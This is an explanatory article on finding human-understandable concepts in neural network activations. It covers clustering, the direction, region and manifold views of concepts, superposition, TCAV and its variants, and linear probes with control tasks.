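# Whether simple clustering can discover human-understandable concepts in neural network activations

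## Activations, concepts, and what it would mean for clustering to suffice

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this in a series of steps called layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Nobody writes the rules for these computations by hand. They are set by training, which adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs improve, so the lists of numbers in the middle of the network come without labels. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, often by looking for concepts, which are properties of inputs that people can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "place name".

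Clustering is one of the simplest ways to look for concepts in a network's activations. A clustering algorithm sorts points into groups whose members lie close together, and it needs no labels. If inputs that share a concept have activations near one another, a researcher could cluster the activations, look at a few members of each group, and identify what the network has learned. Whether this works depends on how concepts are arranged in the activations and on what counts as success.

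### Activations as points in a space

An activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a function that takes an input and returns m numbers, one for each of the layer's m neurons. In the image classifiers they studied, the numbers are arranged in a grid. A convolutional layer keeps a coarse map of the picture, with one number per channel at every position. Each channel corresponds roughly to one kind of pattern that the layer checks for across the picture. Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into a single list, so a map of 8 by 8 positions with 1,000 channels would become an activation of 64,000 numbers.

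A patch of an image can have its own activation. One way to get it is to take the channel values at a single position of the activation map. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) used a cruder method. They cut each photograph into segments, resized every segment to the size of a full picture, and ran it through the network as if it were a whole image.

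Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce one activation per token at every layer. A sentence of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore yields 640 activations. The activation for a token reflects the text before it, so the numbers for "Monday" vary from sentence to sentence.

If each activation had only two numbers, we could plot it as a dot on paper. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses activations with 768 numbers per image and 1,536 per sentence from Yelp reviews. The distance between two activations of this size is still the square root of the summed squared differences, and there is still an angle between them. Ghorbani and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that distance in the final layers of large image classifiers is a good guide to how similar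 two images look to people. That finding is a large part of the case for trying clustering.

### Three pictures of a concept

The most common picture makes a concept a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, describe an activation as a weighted sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is a fixed direction belonging to one concept (their word is "feature") and each f is a number for how strongly that concept is present. A French sentence about a dog would have an activation made of some amount of the "French" direction, some amount of the "dog" direction, and further terms for everything else about it. The claim that networks work like this goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. One argument for it is that a neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs,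 so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a concept stored as a direction in a single step.

A concept might instead be a region, a group of activations that lie near one another. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) starts from evidence that activations bunch together by meaning. The regions it found in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, varied widely in size. Some were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in varying contexts, while others covered a whole theme, such as films. Other themes, such as emotions, spanned several neighbouring regions.

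The region and direction views differ most for inputs that contain several concepts. In the direction view, the concepts add together in the activation, whereas the strictest region view assigns each activation to exactly one region. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses this strict approach and labels each region by the feature that dominates there. Rumbelow acknowledges that finding an activation near both region A and region B does not decompose it into A plus B.

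The remaining picture covers concepts that need more than one dimension. Days of the week are the standard example, since Sunday has to sit next to both Saturday and Monday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days arranged in order around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace (a flat slice) of the activation space of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also gave a test for whether such a shape is one concept or several simpler ones. A shape fails the test if it can be rotated and shifted so that it splits into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as dog breeds might be. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also report curved shapes for age, temperature and colour in Llama-3.1-8B. They call these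 shapes "manifolds", a word they admit is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and treat a direction as the special case where the shape is a straight ray.

It is not always clear which picture fits. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) favours curves, because distances along them matched differences in the model's output better than straight-line distances did. The straight-line correlation was still 0.89 for weekdays, but only 0.36 for ages. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether anything lies between neighbouring days on the weekday circle. They ran 32,799 snippets of web text, each ending in a weekday, through Llama-3.1-8B. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart, so the groups overlapped.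 They then made seven versions of each snippet, one per weekday, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven distinct clusters appeared.

So the weekdays look more like seven regions arranged on a circle than like a continuous ring. But weekdays are already seven separate values, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether colour would behave the same way. The procedure also poses a problem for clustering, because the clusters stood out only after the researchers had removed the context's contribution, and writing the seven versions required already knowing to vary the weekday.

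### Superposition

A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A network may need to represent far more concepts than a layer has dimensions, and superposition is the idea that it does this by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which causes some interference between them.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the case of three concepts, A, B and C, in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The estimate of how much of a concept an activation contains is the activation's projection onto that concept's direction, with any negative value replaced by zero. The table shows the results when each concept is either absent or present at strength 1.

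| Concepts present | Activation | Projections on A, B, C | Reading after removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the reading is exact. When two are present, it identifies the right pair but gives each only half its true strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the activation is identical to that of an input containing none of them, so the eight possible combinations produce only seven distinct activations, and no method could tell those two inputs apart.

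How much concepts interfere when they share dimensions depends on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on synthetic data to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from toy networks to real ones.

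### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier represents stripes. She collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, and checks whether she can tell the two sets' activations apart. This approach is supervised because it starts from a concept that somebody has named. Kim and colleagues train a simple classifier on the two sets of activations and keep the direction that separates them, which they call a concept activation vector. Anyone who can gather a few dozen examples can define a concept this way.

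Testing for concepts chosen in advance cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. Ghorbani and colleagues make this criticism, and their own results include a good example. For the class "basketball", the most important concept to the classifier they studied was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. A researcher who tested "ball" and "hoop" would have got sensible results and missed the jerseys. The unsupervised question is which concepts are there in the first place. A method that answers it returns a set of candidates, known as a dictionary, whose entries may be groups, directions or regions. Someone then has to work out what each entry means.

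Looking for a unit that matches a concept and looking for the concept that matches a unit can give different results. Zhang and colleagues, who treat a concept as a set of examples, illustrate this with a unit that is active for every picture of a tiger and also for pictures of cars. A researcher looking for a "tiger" unit would accept this one, but if she started from the unit and looked at what activates it, she would find "tiger or car", which is not a concept anyone would have named.

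### Four standards for "suffice"

Clustering answers the unsupervised question, and there are four senses in which its answer could be good enough.

1. Coherence: people who look at the members of a group agree that they belong together.
2. Match: the groups line up with concepts that people had already labelled.
3. Use: the network relies on the groups, so that moving an activation from one to another changes the output accordingly.
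4. Coverage: the groups taken together account for most of what the layer represents.

Coherence is the easiest to test, because you can show people the groups and ask whether they are coherent. Testing match requires a list of labelled concepts, and the result depends on the list. Rumbelow, for instance, checks her regions against 500 named concepts from a benchmark called AxBench, using labelled texts to pick the best region for each. But those names come from automatic descriptions of the entries in another method's dictionary, so a good score is weaker evidence than agreement with labels that people chose independently. A group that matches nothing on a list may be noise or a concept that the list left out.

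Showing that a network uses a feature requires an intervention. As Shi and colleagues point out, a feature that people can describe well in words need not be one that the network uses. The weekday circle is an example. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that mentioning an early or late hour shifts a weekday's activation slightly towards the previous or the next day, but the model appears to make little use of position on the circle when it predicts the time. When they pushed activations up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour moved by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction off the circle moved it by between one and two hours.

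Coverage is the hardest to establish, since nobody has a full list of what a layer represents. Researchers use indirect tests instead. In one, they rebuild each activation from the dictionary, feed the rebuilt version to the rest of the network, and check whether the network still behaves as before. In another, they train a classifier on the groups alone and compare its accuracy with that of one trained on the full activations. Rumbelow's regions kept up to 90.5% of the accuracy, which is respectable, but it covers only the properties somebody chose to test. Elhage and colleagues also raise the possibility that a network represents things people don't yet understand, such as an unknown chemical regularity in a model that predicts how proteins fold.

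A method can do extremely well on coherence and badly on coverage, as the work of Ghorbani and colleagues shows. They clustered image segments from one class at a time, then removed from each cluster the segments least like the others. To test coherence, they showed people five segments from one cluster and one from elsewhere, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Participants were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for groups built from concepts that humans had labelled by hand. The clusters were at least as coherent as the human-labelled groups, but the removal step was designed to make them so. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of grass that appears in only one photograph of a police van. Its segments are too few to form a cluster, so they are discarded. This is sensible if the goal is to explain why the network predicts "police van", but the layer still produced an activation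 for the grass, and the resulting dictionary has no entry for it.

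## Testing whether images of a concept separate from random images

A researcher interested in the grass that Ghorbani's clustering discarded can test for it directly. The best-known supervised method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. TCAV finds a direction for the concept in one layer's activations, then measures whether moving the activations in that direction raises the network's score for a class.

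### From two sets of images to a direction

In this example, the concept is stripes and the class is zebras. As before, the researcher trains a linear classifier to separate one layer's activations for striped photographs from those for random ones. The classifier computes a weighted sum w · a + b of the numbers in an activation a, and labels the activation "striped" if the sum is positive. The activations for which the sum is zero form a flat boundary perpendicular to the vector w. Scaled to length 1, w is the concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes.

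Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine to find that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which images generated to excite a dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

In an invented example, a layer produces only two numbers for each photograph. Three striped photographs have activations (5, 4), (2, 8) and (7, 3), and three random photographs have (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 0). The line 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 3.9 separates the two sets with the widest gap, so the CAV is (0.8, 0.6).

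### From a direction to a score

A good boundary doesn't show that the network uses stripes to recognise zebras. To test that, Kim and colleagues take photographs of zebras and compute how quickly the zebra score changes as each photograph's activation moves along the CAV:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation for photograph x, v is the CAV, and h is the rest of the network, from this layer up to the zebra score. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises with each number in the activation. The sensitivity S(x) is positive when a small step from f(x) towards "striped" raises the zebra score.

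The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. The table continues the invented example with five zebra photographs.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, −1.2) | 0.08 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 0.4 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.2 |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 2.4 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 5, although its sensitivity is 30 times smaller. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could take size into account, but they preferred the share of positive sensitivities because it is easy to read.

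Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even if both sets are random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and run a t-test on the resulting TCAV scores. The null hypothesis is a score of 0.5, the expected score for a CAV that raises the zebra score as often as it lowers it. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, "dotted" got a high TCAV score for zebras, but that result failed the test. Among the results that passed, "striped" always scored highest.

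### What the first experiments found

The classifiers' accuracy on images kept out of training roughly shows where in the network a concept becomes available. Kim and colleagues found that the classifiers separated colours accurately at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers. This fits the older finding that early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and later layers combine them. Kim and colleagues treat the accuracies as a lower bound, since a linear classifier can miss a concept that a more flexible one would find.

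TCAV scores are hard to check because nobody knows in advance what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues therefore built a dataset that let them find out, using pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. In one version of the data the caption always named the right class, and in the others they replaced a set share of the captions with random words. They trained four networks on different versions and then tested each network on pictures without captions. The more a network had relied on the captions rather than the objects, the worse it should do on these pictures.

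For cabs, all four networks relied mostly on the object, and the object's TCAV score was high in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the object as the captions became less reliable, and the object's TCAV score rose too. For comparison, Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, and asked how important the object and the caption were to the network. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

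This is good evidence that TCAV can work, but the two candidate concepts were easier to isolate than most real concepts. They looked nothing alike, and Kim and colleagues could make clean examples of each, for instance by scrambling every pixel outside the caption.

The researchers also tested TCAV on a network that grades eye damage from diabetes on a five-point scale. One type of aneurysm had a fairly high TCAV score for the mildest grade of damage, even though doctors associate it with the next grade up. The network did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight.

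### What the random images contribute

A CAV depends as much on the random images as on the concept images. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) calls it a "relative" vector, which points from the activations of one set towards those of the other. Anything that differs consistently between the two sets, such as background, lighting or photographic style, can help the classifier. If the striped photographs are close-ups of fabric and the random ones are ordinary scenes, the classifier can do well by separating close-ups from scenes, and the "stripes" direction will be partly a "close-up" direction.

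Repeating the procedure 500 times does not solve this. The t-test catches directions that change from one random set to the next, but the difference between close-ups and scenes would appear in every run.

One remedy is to use images of related concepts as the negative examples. Kim and colleagues do this when they train "relative" CAVs, using pictures of dotted and meshed textures as the negative examples for "striped". Since all the pictures show textures, the classifier has to find something specific to stripes. The resulting vector represents stripes as opposed to dots and mesh, a narrower concept than stripes as opposed to everything else. Researchers can also check a CAV by sorting new images by how well they line up with it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, so the vector probably represented suits or ties.

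In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show how much the negative set can matter. They trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and made CAVs for the features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks or irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as negatives, the classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

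But with the better classifiers, the vector for "regular blood vessels" was more similar to the one for "irregular blood vessels" than to any other, though the two should point in roughly opposite directions. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two concepts shared a negative set. Both vectors would then point away from "no visible vessels" and towards "visible vessels", and carry little information about whether the vessels are regular. The pattern disappeared when they went back to random negatives.

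They conclude that neither version gives TCAV scores worth interpreting. The case is worrying because the scores looked fine. In both versions, many agreed across layers, and the irregular features had high scores for malignant images, as a dermatologist would expect.

### Layers, entangled concepts and position

The same work examines three other ways a CAV can mislead. Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset for this called Elements, whose images contain simple shapes, each with a colour, texture and position. Because they define the classes themselves, they know which properties an accurate network has to use.

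The layer a researcher chooses can change a concept's measured influence on a class, even when classifiers identify the concept accurately at every layer. In a network trained on the Elements dataset, classifiers identified shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. But the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" when measured at one layer and a negative influence at the next. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, classifiers identified "striped" with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested. The concept had a clear positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in the penultimate layer but no apparent influence in earlier layers.

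To see how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues scored each concept-class pair from 0, when the layers are evenly split on the direction of the influence, to 1, when they all agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50. So layers usually agree, but 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ResNet-50 scores were 0.5 or lower.

Nicolson and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect some disagreement between layers. Two vectors are consistent if adding one to any activation in the earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the other in the later layer. They prove that this is possible only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats at intervals of exactly the first vector. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form. They also searched directly for the later-layer vector that best matched a given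 earlier one, and some mismatch always remained. They guess that the vectors in different layers capture different aspects of the concept.

Entanglement means that a vector made for one concept also responds to another. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape were unrelated, and the "red" and "triangle" vectors showed no positive association. In the second, every red shape was a triangle, and the two vectors became slightly similar. In the third, every triangle was also red, and the vectors were almost as similar to each other as repeated versions of the same vector. Concepts that exclude each other often had opposed vectors, so the "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green".

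This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. In the first version only those two concepts had high scores, but in the second "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues think this is misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set and so probably did not rely on colour. But that accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on colour, because every red shape in the second version is a triangle, and a network could treat redness as extra evidence for a triangle without ever making a mistake. The TCAV score alone doesn't show whether a network uses red or merely represents red and triangles in similar directions.

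Position matters because a flattened convolutional activation has a separate block of numbers for each part of the image. If the stripes are always on the left in the concept images, the CAV will have large values for the left-hand positions and values near zero elsewhere, so it will represent "stripes on the left". A researcher can detect this by reshaping the CAV into the original grid and measuring the length of the vector at each position.

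Nicolson and colleagues also compared a vector for stripes on the left with one for stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the first had a high TCAV score, while the second often scored no differently from a random direction. Comparing such vectors can therefore show whether a network treats a concept differently depending on where it appears.

### The perpendicular and the difference of means

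Even with ideal images, the vector perpendicular to a classifier's boundary may not point in the direction in which the concept moves activations. In the invented example, the CAV was (0.8, 0.6). The mean of the striped activations minus the mean of the random ones is (4, 4), whose direction is (0.71, 0.71), about eight degrees from the CAV. Using this direction instead of the CAV makes the sensitivity of photograph 2 negative and reduces the TCAV score from 0.8 to 0.6.

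The two directions differ because one is chosen to detect the concept and the other describes how the concept changes activations. Suppose that stripes raise the first number in an activation and leave the second alone, while bright lighting raises both equally. A classifier that uses only the first number will confuse stripes with bright lighting. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of lighting, so a better classifier's perpendicular will point towards (1, −1), although stripes move activations along (1, 0). The direction (1, −1) is suitable for detecting stripes. But a researcher who moves an activation along it and watches the zebra score is testing the combined effect of adding stripes and lowering the second number, which has nothing to do with stripes.

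Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call these unrelated signals "distractors" and propose a correction. A classifier predicts the label (concept or no concept) from the activation. They instead predict the activation from the label, by a separate linear regression for each number in the activation. With only two labels, the solution is the difference of the two means:

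v = mean(concept activations) − mean(other activations)

A pattern-based CAV is the line from the centroid of one group to the centroid of the other. The groups come from human labels rather than clustering.

To test which version is closer to a concept's true direction, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in the concept. They added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and swapped body parts on synthetic birds. They used the change in activation within each pair as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classification network, pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than the perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary was. But the perpendicular was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

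The effect on TCAV varied by network. Each class of synthetic bird was defined by a single part, and the other parts were random. An accurate network therefore had to use the defining part, and that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave scores of 0 or 1 in all three networks tested, but CAVs perpendicular to a classifier's decision boundary gave scores closer to 0.5 in two of them.

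Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to train networks to ignore the timestamps. They estimated how much of VGG16's predictions depended on the timestamp, using a method that traces a prediction back to pixels. That share dropped from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based CAV and to no lower than 54% with the others. No version made much difference in the other two networks.

However, taking the difference of means does not correct for a badly chosen negative set. Lighting that varies equally in both sets averages out, but if every striped photograph is a close-up and no random one is, the difference of means includes the effect of close-ups. Pahde and colleagues also recommend keeping the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary for deciding whether a concept is present.

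### Why more images may not settle a score

CAVs and TCAV scores vary from one sample of images to another. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) found that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, so doubling N roughly halves the variance. The pattern was clearest for CAVs made from the difference of means, including in CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions.

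A TCAV score need not settle down in the same way. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace the problem to the step that keeps only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose that, for a given image, the estimated sensitivity is normally distributed around its true value μ with variance σ²/N. The chance that it comes out positive is then

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N μ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is clearly above or below zero, more images push this chance towards 1 or 0. But if μ is zero, the chance is Φ(0) = ½ for any N. The estimate itself gets steadily closer to zero, while its sign remains a coin flip. The scores are therefore least reliable for concepts with little or no influence, which are often the ones a researcher is unsure about.

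They solve this by replacing each yes-or-no vote with Φ(S/τ), where S is the image's sensitivity and τ is the standard deviation of S due to sampling. A sensitivity far from zero still counts as almost 0 or 1, and one near zero counts as about ½. Under their assumptions, the result is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

If τ is 0.4 for every photograph in the invented example, the five votes become 1.00, 0.58, 0.84, 0.31 and 1.00, and their average is 0.75. Replacing the perpendicular with the difference of means lowers the average to 0.70. The same small change in the vector's direction lowered the original score from 0.8 to 0.6.

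Schnoor and colleagues also recommend training one CAV on all the available images and estimating its uncertainty separately. The usual practice since Kim and colleagues has been to split the images into many small sets and train a CAV on each, but small sets give noisier vectors, which pull the average score towards 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues show that a suitably scaled version of their score has the same expected value as the average over many CAVs, with no greater variance. These guarantees depend on the normal model and cover only sampling noise, so this procedure would not remove the effect of a consistent difference between the two sets of images either.

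Other recent variants compute the vector differently. FastCAV, a 2025 method that Schnoor and colleagues describe, subtracts the mean of all the examples from the mean of the concept examples. This gives the same direction as a pattern-based CAV, because the overall mean lies on the line between the means of the concept and non-concept examples.

### Curved boundaries

All of these methods assume that one direction is enough to separate images of a concept from other images. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example where it isn't. The activations of zebras, tigers, lions and cows form four clusters at the corners of a square, with zebras and tigers at opposite corners. A straight line can cut off any single corner, so the network can tell the four animals apart. But no straight line separates zebras and tigers from lions and cows, so a linear classifier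 for "striped" will fail. Training doesn't prevent this arrangement, because the network is given labels for animals but not for stripes.

Crabbé and van der Schaar require only that nearby activations in a crowded part of the space should agree about whether the concept is present. They define a density for the concept at any point a,

ρ(a) = average of κ(a, p) over concept examples p − average of κ(a, n) over other examples n

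where κ is a measure of closeness that shrinks with distance. The density is positive where concept examples crowd around a more than the others do. Evaluating it means comparing a with every example, so in practice they train a support vector classifier with the same κ, which needs only some of the examples and draws a curved boundary. The side of the boundary where the concept is mostly present is the concept activation region (CAR), and it can include several separate clusters.

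Crabbé and van der Schaar compared curved and flat boundaries on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species. For each concept, they fitted the boundaries to 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, then tested them on 100 new examples. The curved boundaries were substantially more accurate, with the largest gains in the last layers. They point out that flat boundaries have an advantage in the earlier layers because those layers have more dimensions, which makes any two sets of points easier to separate.

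A curved boundary has no single perpendicular direction, so they also had to replace the TCAV score. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the concept's region. They correlated each score, across pairs of class and concept, with the share of the class's images that people had labeled as showing the concept.

| Dataset | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
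|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar read this as showing that TCAR gives the more faithful explanation. But TCAR estimates how many images in the class show the concept, so any accurate concept detector would do well on this comparison. TCAV is meant to measure whether the concept affects the class score, and a network could ignore a concept that appears in every image of a class. TCAR cannot detect when this happens because it doesn't use the derivative of the class score.

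The same difficulty affects their medical example. They trained a network on records from 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it, then looked for the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. Here a flat boundary identified the grades with 90–100% accuracy, and they conclude that the network had discovered the grading system for itself. But doctors calculate the grade from two scores that the network received as inputs, so the classifiers might have succeeded simply because the layer still carried those scores.

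## What linear separability shows and what it leaves open

A linear classifier can separate striped photographs from random ones even if the network has not learned the concept of stripes. The layer may have so many activations that almost any two sets of photographs can be separated, or the classifier may have memorised its examples. Even a sound result supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it.

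### How often separation happens by chance

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of dividing a set of points in two a flat boundary can achieve. If there are N points and each gets one of two labels, there are 2^N possible labellings. In d dimensions, a boundary through the origin can separate

S(N, d) = 2 · Σ C(N − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

of them, where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Duplicate photographs would break this assumption.

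Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first N points that some boundary separates. If such a boundary can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. If not, the new point can only go on one side, and the old labelling produces one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so S(N, d − 1) of the old labellings count twice:

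S(N + 1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d − 1)

Applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above. For four points in a plane, the sum is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, out of 16 possible labellings.

When N is no larger than d, the sum comes to 2^N, so every labelling is separable. When N is twice d, exactly half are. The share falls quickly as N grows further, and with 200 points in 50 dimensions it is below one in a trillion.

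In a layer that produces 2,048 numbers for each photograph, a flat boundary can separate 50 striped photographs from 50 random ones. It can also split the same 100 photographs into two sets of 50 in any of the roughly 10^29 possible ways, including splits made by tossing coins. Perfect separation of the training photographs is therefore no evidence that the layer represents stripes. The same would be true with 2,000 photographs.

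The useful test is the boundary's accuracy on photographs that weren't used to draw it. If the labels were random, accuracy on new photographs would be about 50%. With 50 new photographs, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so 60% accuracy would be weak evidence and 90% would be strong.

### Control tasks

Testing on new examples rules out chance only if the examples really are new, and in language they often aren't, because the same words recur. A probe (a classifier trained on activations to predict a label) could learn that "dog" is a noun and label it correctly in every new sentence, even if the layer represented nothing about nouns in general.

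Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this memorising a probe can do. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

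The probes tested on ELMo, an early language model, all did about equally well on the real task of choosing among 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, through a 10-number bottleneck | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

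The large hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 points on the random one. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe also tended to mislabel "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually got this right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself. If so, it computed a category that the network's layer did not supply. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although even they memorised a great deal.

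Control tasks are a disputed measure of a probe's quality. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they look nothing like natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it gets the same label every time, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on the random labels. This made it the least selective of the probes compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but other tests suggested the opposite. The random labels may be easy to learn because activations encode the word's identity, in which case a high score on them partly reflects the layer, not just the probe.

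Researchers still use the idea, but they now design the control around the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a correct answer when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. The paper measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

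For the striped photographs, shuffling the labels would usually be a sufficient control. Each picture appears only once, so memorising the training set doesn't help with new ones. If the test set contains other photographs of a striped sofa from the training set, memorising could help, and shuffling may no longer be enough.

### Probes on untrained networks

Another control, probing a network with random weights, tests whether training made the concept readable. Random weights scramble the input but don't necessarily destroy the information in it, so a linear probe may still be able to recover the concept.

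Hewitt and Liang compared trained and untrained networks too. They passed ELMo's vectors for single words through an untrained network that mixed in the surrounding words at random. A linear probe on the result identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang also describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and Bowman, in which trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probes had fewer training examples.

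The single-word vectors in this baseline came from the trained model, so the baseline isolates the effect of learning to use context but doesn't show how a fully random network would perform. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which tests whether language models represent geometric constraints in technical drawings, uses a random network and a probe trained only on the raw input as controls. If that probe does as well as the one trained on the activations, the network may have done nothing more than pass the input along.

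### What a probe that passes has shown

If a linear probe is accurate on new examples and beats these controls, the concept is linearly readable from the layer, meaning that a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to tell whether the concept is present. This is a real finding because no weighted sum of the photograph's pixels would reliably detect the stripes, even though the pixels contain them too.

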